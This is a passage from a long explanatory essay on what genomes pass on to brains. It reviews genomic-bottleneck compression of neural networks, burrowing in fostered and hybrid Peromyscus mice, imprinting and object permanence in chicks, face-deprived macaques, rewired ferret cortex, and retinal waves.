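On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks learned no faster than randomly initialized ones once their head start was taken into account. When shifted along the time axis, their learning curves matched that of a randomly initialized network. The result surprised Shuvaev and colleagues, but it fits their training objective, which did not include learning speed. It also shows that a network can inherit skill without inheriting a readiness to learn, which matters because the evolution-as-pre-training view usually assumes that a newborn has both.

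The inherited weights also did not always help with a different task. Shuvaev and colleagues used the genome for handwritten digits to set a network's initial weights, then trained the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights. They suspect that the genome had captured only digits because both tasks are too simple to require general knowledge of images.

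Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked much better. Copying all the trained weights cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Shuvaev and colleagues got the same benefit after compressing the weights into 92 times fewer numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

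The house-number result gives some support to the evolution-as-pre-training view, since nearly everything useful in a trained network survived the bottleneck. The differences between layers favour a view closer to the in-between one. Early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, while late layers sort pictures into the categories of one task. Animals whose descendants will face changing circumstances would benefit from passing on the early layers and leaving the late ones to be learned. Shuvaev and colleagues note that early visual neurons are also more alike across species than later ones.

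### How much the compression ratios mean

Even 3,500-fold compression is less than a hundredth of what the human genome would need. Alexei Koulakov, who wrote the paper with Shuvaev and Zador, acknowledges in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* that technology "cannot yet match" the brain's compression.

The compression ratios also depend on how many more weights the original network had than it needed. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights reaches 93% accuracy on MNIST. The 1,973-number genome is only about four times smaller than that network, for roughly the same accuracy. Barabási and colleagues also built weights from a random matrix and a small trained one, a method with no biological inspiration, and got above 90% accuracy with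 less than a thousandth of the usual number of parameters. So the large ratios on MNIST are partly due to how easy the task is.

Shuvaev and colleagues respond to the shortfall by arguing that a g-network's minimum size grows slowly with the number of neurons. The g-network doesn't store a list of connections, which would be far too long for the genome even after unneeded ones were removed. Its minimum size depends on the length of the labels, and *N* neurons need labels of only log₂ *N* digits, or 37 digits for 10¹¹ neurons. A g-network of the shape used for MNIST would then need 74 inputs instead of 20, and would grow from 951 parameters to 2,571.

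This shows that the method can describe a network as large as a brain, but the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can do that too. The experiments don't come close to testing whether so few numbers could describe a *useful* network of that size. A harder task probably needs a larger g-network, as the lower accuracies on CIFAR-10 suggest.

The g-network also receives the layout of the image as input, so the artificial genome's 1,973 numbers don't have to encode it. The labels for MNIST pixels encode their horizontal and vertical positions so that neighbouring positions differ by a single digit. A real embryo has to use its genes to set up the equivalent chemical tags.

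For CIFAR-10, the p-network was convolutional: each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all patches share the same weights. When Barabási and colleagues let every position in a small convolutional network have its own weights, the number of weights rose about sevenfold, from 61,706 to more than 420,000. Shuvaev and colleagues say they kept the architecture fixed, and they describe convolution as a prior that removes most connections in advance. A genome could probably specify such a repeated pattern with little information. Still, engineers supplied it here, so the experiment compresses the result of training within a good design and provides little evidence about where the design came from.

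Shuvaev has suggested using the method to unfold a large language model layer by layer on a phone, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. By the earlier estimate, fitting such a model into the genome would require roughly 13,000-fold compression, only about four times the BeamRider ratio. But a language model also stores many names, dates and other facts that follow no general rule, and a g-network can save space only where there is a pattern.

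### Passing learned weights back

In step 2 of the algorithm, the genome changes to match what the p-network has just learned. This is the kind of inheritance the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed in, where animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

Shuvaev and colleagues concede that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the outcome resembles that of ordinary evolution because of the Baldwin effect. If learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, selection favours genes that make it easier to learn. After many generations, the behaviour may need no learning at all, so the animals appear to have inherited what their ancestors learned.

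The Baldwin effect explains how evolution could reach the same result, but evolution would still be slower. On MNIST, each cycle gives the g-networks about 120,000 target values to match. Even the generous bound in the previous section allows natural selection only a few hundred bits per generation. So the experiment is good evidence that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but weak evidence that selection could find them.

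In Barabási and colleagues' model, a matrix *X* records how strongly each neuron expresses each of a few genes, a matrix *O* records which genes' products attract or repel one another, and the network's weights are *W* = *XOX*ᵀ. Training adjusts *X* and *O* directly and discards *W* after every step, so no learned weights are copied and there is no lifetime of learning to inherit. In a spatial version, each gene's expression is centered on one point on a grid of neurons and fades with distance, which takes only three numbers per gene and layer to describe. With around 150 numbers, a compression of about 4,000-fold, this version reached over 80% accuracy on MNIST. Training still uses gradient descent instead of selection, so the objection about speed remains.

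In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026), each network in a population inherits a full set of starting weights, trains briefly, and is then tested. The best performers produce offspring, which inherit their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favors starting weights that help a network learn well.

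After 2,000 generations, their networks could balance a simulated pole for only about 5 time steps, no better than untrained ones, while both plain gradient descent and plain evolution reached the maximum of 1,000. Another task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again started no better than random ones, but the training they needed to master the task fell from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. On this task they learned faster but had no head start, which is nearly the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result.

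The journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews in August 2026, called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer found it implausible that evolution could pass on every weight, which the genomic bottleneck rules out. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with a single network that alternates between brief training and random changes, to check how much selection contributed. The other reviewer thought the method nearly identical to one published in 2020 and suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. Each network trained for 100 passes before its test, while the evolved networks needed 148 for mastery, so a somewhat longer training lifetime might have produced quite different results.

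Barabási and colleagues have better evidence that readiness to learn can pass through a bottleneck. They used Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. The network is given one example each of five unfamiliar characters, is trained for two steps, and then has to classify new examples. An outer loop adjusts the wiring rules to improve accuracy after those two steps. Networks with unrestricted starting weights reached 89.5% accuracy, those with tenfold compression 90.5%, and those with 1,000-fold compression 83.2%. The unrestricted networks also got worse if the outer loop ran too long, while the compressed ones didn't. A small genome can apparently store an ability to learn new characters, provided that the outer loop selects for it.

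### Cell types and repeated circuits

Real genomes specify types of cell rather than labelling each neuron, and chance determines many of the individual connections. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Zador's laboratory, builds this into the model. The model's genome stores a mean and a variance for each pair of cell types, and development draws each weight at random from the corresponding normal distribution. Using a single cell type gives something close to the ordinary random start of an untrained network, and using as many types as neurons gives no compression.

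On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this random version did worse than the original algorithm at mild compression but better at high compression. In a walking task, networks drawn from the distributions also outperformed one whose weights were all set to the mean. Networks from the same genome varied a lot. Among 100 of them controlling a simulated four-legged robot, skill on rough ground had no significant correlation with skill on stairs. This supports Mitchell and Cheney's idea that a genome specifies a range of brains, and that the range can be good even though no single brain in it is planned. Lachi and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, not an accurate picture of evolution. *Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes a related "initialization genome", in which only the distributions of a network's starting weights would evolve, and suggests that this might explain abilities such as walking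 in newborn hoofed animals.

A genome can also save space by reusing circuits, as the cortex seems to do. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The tasks required memory, such as determining whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Each time the network learned one length, the experimenters added another copy of the module for the next length. The copies shared their internal wiring, and a small g-network generated only the connections from one module to the next.

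Training those connections directly takes 6,400 parameters for each link between modules of 80 neurons, and the total grows with the number of modules and the square of their size. With the g-network, the number of parameters stayed nearly constant as the network grew. The generated connections were also simpler. Across 30 modules, two to six basic patterns could reconstruct them with 90% fidelity, compared with more than 20 for directly trained ones. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage better. However, the savings were limited when modules were small, and some g-networks took a long time to start learning. Hamidi and colleagues trained the g-network by gradient descent on the task itself, so the experiment shows that a compact wiring rule is sufficient but doesn't test ability at birth.

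Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, describe how much a genome could save by combining cell types with repeated circuits. Their example has 10 cortical areas with 10 cell types each and 100 neurons of each type. A yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons takes 100 million bits. Specifying one of four kinds of connection for each pair of cell types in each pair of areas takes 20,000 bits, and if every pair of areas follows one of four standard plans, 1,000 bits are enough. (The totals printed in the paper are higher, but these are what its formulas give.)

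They then evolved such plans without gradient descent in the outer loop. Each plan specified which of two cell types connected to which, and how. The resulting networks learned a small classification task, and the plan whose network learned best survived to the next generation. The search produced a circuit that performs backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a network should change. A larger network with this circuit reached 96% accuracy after training.

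Here the genome contains only the layout of a circuit that can learn, without trained weights or knowledge of the task. This is a very pure case of evolution as design, and it requires neither Lamarckian inheritance nor a large genome. But Granier and colleagues fixed the types of neuron and connection in advance, choosing ones they already knew could be combined to implement backpropagation, whereas real evolution had to produce those types as well.

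## Animals raised without the usual experience: mice, chicks, monkeys and ferrets

The network experiments show what a small genome could pass on. To find out what animals' genomes actually pass on, biologists use controlled rearing, in which they withhold or replace an experience that a young animal would normally have and see what develops anyway.

If an ability develops in an animal raised without a particular experience, the animal didn't need that experience to acquire it. If the ability doesn't develop, the result is harder to interpret. The animal may normally learn the ability from that experience, or the experience may only keep an inherited circuit in working order, since circuits that go unused early in life can waste away.

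### Mice raised by another species

The oldfield mouse of the southeastern United States digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, and a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the top. Its close relative, the deer mouse, digs only one short tunnel to a nest. In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* (2013), Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra measured wild oldfield burrows at eight sites and found an average total length of 181 cm. Burrows in silty soil were shallower but no shorter.

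Oldfield mice born in a laboratory dig the burrow of their species even if they have never seen one or touched soil, according to Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*. The mice might still learn something from their parents, so Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, swapped pups between the two species and gave each young mouse a single chance to dig.

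| | Raised by own species | Raised by the other species |
|---|---|---|
| Deer mice that dug a complete burrow (from 27 days old) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Oldfield mice that dug an escape tunnel | 22 of 53 | 8 of 16 |

None of the fostered deer mice dug an escape tunnel. The fostered oldfield mice dug tunnels at least as long as those of oldfield mice raised by their own parents. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of fostering, but it would have detected a change from one species' burrow to the other's.

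Oldfield mice also start digging young. Some dug escape tunnels at 19 days old, five days before the usual age of weaning, and these first burrows were small versions of the adult design. Deer mice dug no complete burrows until they were 27 days old. The oldfield mice had no general physical advantage, since they were smaller than deer mice of the same age and ran shorter distances on a wheel.

The two species can interbreed, which allows geneticists to look for the DNA behind the difference. Weber and colleagues mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse, and all 13 offspring dug escape tunnels as oldfield mice do, even though they had developed in a deer mouse's womb. The fostering experiment couldn't rule out an effect of the womb, because its pups had developed inside mothers of their own species before they were fostered.

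Next, the hybrids mated with deer mice and produced 272 offspring, each with a one-in-two chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any stretch of DNA. Nearly half (46%) dug an escape tunnel, as expected if a single stretch made the difference. About one in eight dug an entrance tunnel of oldfield length, the proportion expected to inherit the oldfield version of three separate stretches (½ × ½ × ½). A search of the animals' DNA matched both estimates, finding three regions associated with entrance-tunnel length and a fourth, on another chromosome, associated with the escape tunnel.

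The three length regions explain only about 15% of the variation among the offspring, partly because much of the variation in burrow length isn't genetic. But their average effects are large. Each oldfield version adds about 3 cm, and mice with all three differed in burrow length from mice with none by nearly as much as the two species differ from each other.

Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, bred deer mice that carried one such region of oldfield DNA, a single stretch making up less than 0.5% of the genome. These mice dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm instead of 11.0 cm. The experimenters then filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Both species used the same six movements, but powerful kicks with both hind legs made up 30% of an oldfield mouse's digging movements and only 3% of a deer mouse's. The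 transferred region raised the share of kicks from about 4% to 8%. The region had no detectable effect on how soon the mice started digging or how long they kept digging, although oldfield mice spend more time digging than deer mice.

So evolution seems to have lengthened the burrow by adjusting how often the animal uses movements it already had and how much it wants to dig. Adjustments like these need little DNA, and Hoekstra and Robinson think it unlikely that any gene is "for burrowing". But genetic mapping can only find places where the two species' DNA differs. Both species inherit the ability to dig a tunnel and hollow out a chamber, so crossing them cannot show how much DNA that ability requires.

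Fostering has very different effects on other behaviour, even in close relatives of these mice. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes an experiment in which cotton mice raised by white-footed mice grew up to mate with white-footed mice. White-footed males also adopted their foster family's preferences, but white-footed females still preferred their own species. Wild deer mice on islands differ in aggression from those on the mainland, but Hoekstra and Robinson report that the difference disappeared in offspring raised in the same laboratory.

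### Chicks that have seen one object

A useful burrow has the same shape in every generation, so selection can encode how to dig one in the genome, but it can't encode what a particular object looks like. A newly hatched chick imprints on (becomes attached to) a conspicuous moving thing that it sees early in life, normally its mother, and then has to recognise her from any angle. Chicks also imprint on objects shown on a screen.

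Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses imprinting in chicks to study how vision begins. The chicks hatch in darkness and go straight into chambers whose walls are display screens. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a blog post about the laboratory's work, notes that the experimenters therefore control all the light a chick ever sees.

In an experiment that Wood published in 2013, each chick spent its first week with one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. During the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar object. From the new angle, the familiar object could look less like what the chick had seen in the first week than the unfamiliar object did. The chicks still spent more time with the familiar object, across all 11 new ranges of viewpoint.

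The chick must have something that a week with a single object could not provide. This could be inherited knowledge of how solid objects look when they turn, or a way of learning more from that week than one might expect.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested the second possibility on a neural network. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it, and recorded 80,000 images from its viewpoint for each of the four conditions in which the real chicks were raised. They then trained vision transformers on these images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and learns how to relate them, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together.

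The network had no labels to learn from. It turned each image into a list of numbers, *z*, and training made the lists for successive images more alike. For the image at time *t*, the loss was

−log { [exp(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₖ)/τ) },

where *s* measures how similar two lists are, the sum in the denominator runs over the other images in the batch, and τ, set at 0.5, controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between more and less similar lists. The loss is low when an image's list resembles those of the next two images, which follow within a fifth of a second, and differs from the rest. What a chick sees from one moment to the next is usually the same thing from a slightly different angle. A network that treats neighbours in time as alike will therefore tend to group different views of one object together.

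To test each network, Pandey and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. When they trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth, most of the networks did as well as the chicks or better. When they trained it on only one range and tested it on the other 11, these networks still matched the chicks. Networks that had not been trained on any of the chamber images did worst.

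But the classifier was trained on thousands of labeled images, including some of the unfamiliar object. The chicks had no labels and saw that object only in the tests. Pandey and colleagues ran a fairer version. They trained an add-on to reconstruct images of the familiar object from the network's output, then counted whichever test image it reconstructed better as the network's choice. This needs no labels and resembles a chick approaching whatever best fits its memory. The network chose correctly in 62.1% of 576 comparisons. That is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it is much weaker evidence than the headline result that transformers learn as well as chicks.

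The amount of data is also hard to compare. The network trained on 80,000 different images, which at ten images a second is a little over two hours of looking. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, if its brain learns from a new one every tenth of a second and it sleeps half the time. But the network trained on each image a hundred times, for a total of 8 million presentations, between two and three times as many as a chick would get in a week.

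Even a perfect match would show only that a learner that starts without knowledge of objects can acquire this ability from what a chick sees. Chicks may not learn it that way, because a chick with inherited knowledge of solid objects would pass the same test. The result does remove one argument for inherited knowledge, that a week with one object provides too little information to learn the ability.

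The experimenters also gave the network more than the word "generic" suggests. They chose the rule that things seen close together in time belong together. They programmed the virtual chick to face the object as it walked, keeping it in the centre of view, and to turn its head in all directions whenever it stopped. A real chick needs some inherited tendency to look at and approach things before it can produce such useful images for itself. Pandey and colleagues mention a related limitation, that their network received its images passively while a chick chooses what to look at. Built-in structure also helped. Convolutional networks, which have more of it, beat the comparable transformers by 7.3%.

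Later work from the laboratory clarifies the body's role. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, report that transformers trained on the views of a moving agent change from grouping things by colour to grouping them by shape. The cause was the variety of views of each object, which an animal gets by moving around. The paper names three ingredients of shape perception: a general learner, the experience of a moving body, and realistic sensors. A genome has to provide the learner, the body and the sensors, but none of them contains a description of any shape. In 2026 Pandey, Wood and Wood, in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, moved the start of training back to before birth by simulating the kind of activity the retina generates by itself, which the next section covers.

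The laboratory concludes from these experiments that animals do not need inherited core concepts, according to *Radical Empiricism*, Indiana University's summary of a talk. The summary calls the growth of knowledge in a newborn a "mini-evolution". *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes learning to see as a blind fitting process akin to evolution. On this account, evolution and early learning are alike because both adapt gradually to what they encounter, without insight. In the evolution-as-pre-training view, by contrast, evolution has already done most of the fitting before the animal hatches.

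### Chicks in a world with false physics

One experiment from the same laboratory fits poorly with the laboratory's own conclusion. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) studied whether chicks expect a hidden object to continue to exist.

Eight chicks lived for four days with a virtual object that never went behind anything. Then two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it out of sight, and seven of the eight still went to the right place. Each chick did more than 700 trials, so the results for individual birds are reliable despite the small sample.

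In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, without crossing the gap between them. They saw this thousands of times and never saw an object behave normally. Four others grew up seeing objects hidden normally. The impossible movements were as predictable as the normal ones, so a learner that simply fits whatever it sees should have learned to expect them. In the tests, all eight chicks searched behind the screen the object had gone behind.

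Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks have an inductive bias towards objects that persist and move continuously, and that this bias resists contrary evidence. The second experiment could have a simpler explanation, since a chick that just goes to the last place it saw its companion would also choose that screen. The sliding-screen trials in the first experiment are harder to explain this way, but the chicks from the false world were never given those trials.

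The bias also depends partly on experience. In earlier experiments, chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place were worse at finding hidden objects. The genome also may not fully specify an expectation that exists at hatching. Wood and colleagues suggest that activity in the retina before hatching might train the expectation into the brain, and that a critical period, after which a circuit no longer changes easily, might then fix it in place. In that case, the genome would supply the activity, the learning rule and the timing. The chicks' expectation was already in place when they were tested, and thousands of counterexamples didn't shift it, whereas a network would normally keep adjusting to its data.

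### Monkeys that have never seen a face

Faces vary less across generations than arbitrary objects do, but more than burrows. Every monkey needs to recognise faces, and their basic layout stays the same, but each individual's face is new. Adult monkeys and people have patches of visual cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to anything else, in roughly the same places from one individual to the next. Many researchers took this regularity as a sign that the patches are innate.

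Two experiments seem to disagree about this. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita raised Japanese macaques for months without letting them see any faces. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, they still preferred looking at faces when they were first shown them, and were equally interested in monkey and human faces. Sugita then let them see the faces of only one species, and their preference narrowed to that species.

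In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported on rhesus macaques hand-raised for a year by people who wore masks. The monkeys saw their carers' hands and bodies, and could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* recounts that brain scans showed no face patches in these animals, though patches for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. After the monkeys began seeing faces, their face patches never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

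Both results can be true because an animal can prefer faces without having a face patch. Its gaze could be drawn to faces by a crude detector, perhaps one in the subcortical areas that responds to little more than two dark spots above a third. Such a detector would take very few bits to specify. It would fill the young animal's view with faces, from which the cortex could learn to tell individuals apart. On this reading, the monkey inherits a tendency to look at faces, much like the tendency to follow a parent's gaze in the example of the bear. This fits well with how the preference of Sugita's monkeys narrowed, since the detector would respond to any face and the monkeys would learn finer distinctions from the faces they saw.

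However, Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where their monkeys looked, and the ones that had never seen a face did not look at faces more than at other things. They concluded that even the preference for looking at faces is learned. On their reading, a monkey inherits a map of the visual field. The visual cortex is already laid out at birth so that neighbouring places in the field of view go to neighbouring places in the brain, with separate areas for the centre and the edges. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly fall on the part of the map that handles the centre of view, and a face patch develops there. This would explain why patches appear in the same places in every animal without any inherited information about faces.

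Nobody has fully settled which reading is right. The studies differed in species, age and how they measured looking. *Face processing in animal models* also cites a study of rhesus infants raised without faces, which already seemed to have a rough idea of what a face looks like at three weeks old. That study and Arcaro's could be reconciled if infants start with a weak preference for faces that fades when they see none, but Sugita's monkeys kept their preference for months. Evidence from monkeys raised in nurseries is less useful here. *Preference for facial averageness* reports that infants that had known only other infants strongly preferred their own species' faces, but they had already seen the other infants' faces.

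The two readings agree about the face patches. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* notes that monkeys have no face patches at birth, and *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes how researchers watched them emerge by repeatedly scanning four infants that grew up among other monkeys, two of them from the age of 10 days to more than two years. So the genome does not produce a finished face area. The deprivation experiment alone could not have shown this, because the monkeys raised by masked carers might have been born with a face area that then wasted away. Together, that experiment and the scans of normal infants make a good case that the area forms through seeing faces. The monkeys raised by masked carers recovered poorly, which suggests that the genome also sets a time limit on this learning, although their later surroundings may have differed in other ways.

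### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

If experience can determine what a patch of visual cortex responds to, perhaps it can do the same for larger regions. In the strongest version of this idea, the whole cortex uses one general learning method, and an area becomes visual or auditory only because of the signals it receives. That would save a great deal of space in the genome, as in Granier and colleagues' example.

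The best-known evidence comes from surgery on newborn animals. Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, which has separate parts for each sense. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the operation, which researchers first developed in hamsters and Mriganka Sur's group adapted for ferrets. Surgeons damage one of the eyes' normal targets in the midbrain and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grow into that part, which sends their signals on to the auditory cortex. At birth, fibres from the thalamus have not yet reached the cortex, so the auditory cortex gets visual signals from the start.

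Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex came to respond to light. As *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* summarises the results, they responded best to lines at particular angles and to movement in particular directions, as is typical of neurons in the visual cortex. In 2000 Sur's group trained rewired ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds, then destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus. The ferrets still treated lights as lights rather than as sounds. They lost this ability after the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

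The argument for a general learning method is that evolution cannot have prepared the auditory cortex for signals from the eyes, because no wild ferret's auditory cortex ever receives them. Yet the rewired auditory cortex developed the same kinds of response as visual cortex. The responses must therefore come from the signals and some procedure that both areas share. If two areas with such different jobs share it, other areas probably do too.

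Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They accept that the experiment shows the auditory cortex driving visual behaviour. But the ferrets only had to detect a light and never had to use their new sensitivity to angles, so nobody knows whether it was useful to them. Any sensory area can detect that a signal has arrived, and the auditory cortex may have gone on performing its usual calculation on unusual input. Sur's group came to a similar view, that the auditory and visual cortex may process input alike in some ways to begin with.

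People often conflate the claim that the cortex is uniform with the claim that it is a flexible learner. Makin and Krakauer's interpretation is compatible with a uniform cortex, but it casts doubt on whether the auditory cortex *learned* to see. Suppose a neuron in normal auditory cortex detects sounds that rise in pitch. If the signals came from the eye instead of the ear, nearly the same circuit would detect things that move in one direction. A standard inherited circuit might therefore give much the same result with less learning.

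The cortex was not completely interchangeable either. Sur's group reported that the map of preferred angles was less orderly in the rewired auditory cortex than in normal visual cortex. The auditory part of the thalamus took on some visual features, such as separate clusters of fibres from each eye, but *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation* notes that its cells kept their normal arrangement. Structures that form early seem to limit what later signals can do. The surgery also had to be drastic and take place around birth. Without surgery, the fibres from the eyes reliably reach the visual relay, and the genome has to contain instructions for that, whatever the cortex does with the signals afterwards.

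People who have been blind from an early age provide a natural version of the ferret experiment, since no surgery has rerouted their nerve fibres. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, and the blind readers made mistakes, whereas sighted people feeling raised letters did not. So the visual cortex helps blind readers read by touch.

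However, the same sceptical reply applies here, that signals about touch may reach the visual cortex in everyone but be too weak to matter while the eyes supply something stronger. In a later experiment, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days while they practised Braille, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. The effect vanished within a day after they took the blindfolds off. Five days is hardly enough time to grow new long-distance connections, so most of the wiring was presumably there already. Makin and Krakauer argue more generally that early structure limits what any brain area can do throughout life, and that learning strengthens or weakens what the structure already allows.

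The evidence as a whole suggests that the cortex is fairly uniform in its local circuits and much less uniform in the connections between its areas. The local circuits can share one short description, but the connections between areas need their own instructions. Because there are far fewer areas than neurons, those instructions fit easily in a genome of several hundred megabytes.

### Inherited wiring and inherited conditions for learning

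Burrowing looks more like inherited wiring than any of the other results. A mouse digs its species' burrow at the first attempt, before weaning, even when raised by foster parents that dig a different kind. The evolution-as-pre-training view would predict this behavior, and the behavior corresponds to the accuracy that Shuvaev and colleagues measured in their networks before training. The chicks' expectation that hidden objects persist may be another example, if it comes from the genome rather than from activity before hatching.

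The chicks' recognition of objects, the monkeys' face patches and the visual responses in the ferrets' auditory cortex look more like the products of inherited conditions for learning. Those conditions include a rule that links what is close in time, an orderly map of the visual field, connections from the right sense organ, a tendency to look at certain things, and a period during which learning is easy. They are closer to what an engineer decides before training than to trained weights. The division depends more on whether the same solution works in every generation than on how complicated the behaviour is, since an escape tunnel is fairly elaborate. Selection can build in a solution that keeps working, but the animal has to get details that change from one life to the next from its surroundings.

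## Activity before birth: retinal waves and training on self-generated data

A brain can learn before it has any contact with the outside world. Before a young animal can see, its retina produces bursts of activity that help to organise the visual system. The genome can therefore specify a visual circuit directly, leave it to later experience, or build a source of data to train it.

### How waves sort connections

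A retinal wave starts when a few cells become active spontaneously and excite their neighbours, which excite theirs. The patch of activity spreads slowly across the retina and reaches the ganglion cells, whose fibres carry it into the brain.

*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* divides retinal waves in mice into three stages. The first runs from the sixteenth day after conception until birth. The second lasts about ten days, with roughly one wave a minute, or about 14,000 in all. The third begins around the tenth day after birth and leads up to eye opening, at about two weeks. Mice are born so early in their development that most of their waves come after birth, while chicks have theirs in the egg.

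Fibres from the retina find roughly the right part of the brain by following molecular tags, but at first each fibre connects to too many cells. Waves help sort these connections because neighbouring ganglion cells fire at nearly the same time, while distant ones usually don't.

Suppose a cell in the brain has inputs with activity *x*ⱼ and connection strengths *w*ⱼ, so that its own activity is *y* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. A Hebbian learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together:

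Δ*w*ᵢ = η*x*ᵢ*y*,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Over many waves, the average change is η Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ, where *C*ᵢⱼ is the average of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ and is large if inputs *i* and *j* often fire together. An input therefore gains most if it fires alongside inputs that are already strong. If the total strength is limited, the other inputs weaken. A cell that starts with slightly more input from one spot on the retina ends up connected mainly to that spot.

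The result is an orderly map in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring cells in the brain. *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) reviews evidence that waves refine this map and also separate the inputs from the two eyes. The same rule can explain the separation, since cells in one eye fire together more often than cells in different eyes.

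### Practice for forward motion

Waves can also prepare the brain for what the animal will see. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that the waves of newborn mice start out travelling in random directions, then flow mostly one way for a few days, around nine to eleven days after birth (Williams, *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*). This flow resembles the way the surroundings will stream past the mouse's eyes when it runs forward.

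Ge and colleagues then disrupted the direction of the waves over a longer period. Neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, later responded abnormally to the direction of motion. This suggests that the pattern of the activity matters, not just its presence. The waves' directional bias also depended on the same retinal circuit that detects the direction of motion in adults. So the genome may only need to build the direction of forward motion into the retina, and the waves can then pass it on to the midbrain.

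The role of waves in the retina's own development is less clear. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* examined mutant mice that lack the usual waves during their first week. Their retinas almost lost the ability to distinguish directions of horizontal motion, whereas keeping mice in the dark made little difference. The mutants' later waves had the normal directional bias, so the early waves must contribute in some other way, which nobody has yet identified.

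*Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* found that retinal cells come to prefer lines at particular angles even in mutant mice with drastically reduced retinal waves and in mice raised in the dark. In the same mutants, however, responses to angles are disturbed in the superior colliculus. Direct genetic instructions may therefore play a larger role in the retina, with waves becoming more important further along the visual pathway.

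### Brains without signals, and signals without senses

Neurons signal across most synapses by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues stopped this release in mice throughout development by removing a single protein, Munc18-1. The mice still formed layered brains, with the usual fibre pathways and with synapses recognisable under a microscope. According to *Genetic disorders of neurotransmitter release machinery*, the mice died immediately after birth because they couldn't breathe, and many of their neurons died too.

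Verhage and colleagues concluded that the brain needs neurotransmitter release to maintain its synapses but not to build them. The claim about maintenance now looks doubtful. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* found abnormal levels of 399 proteins in neurons without Munc18-1, some of them before the neurons had working synapses. The neurons may therefore die because they lack Munc18-1, rather than because they receive no signals.

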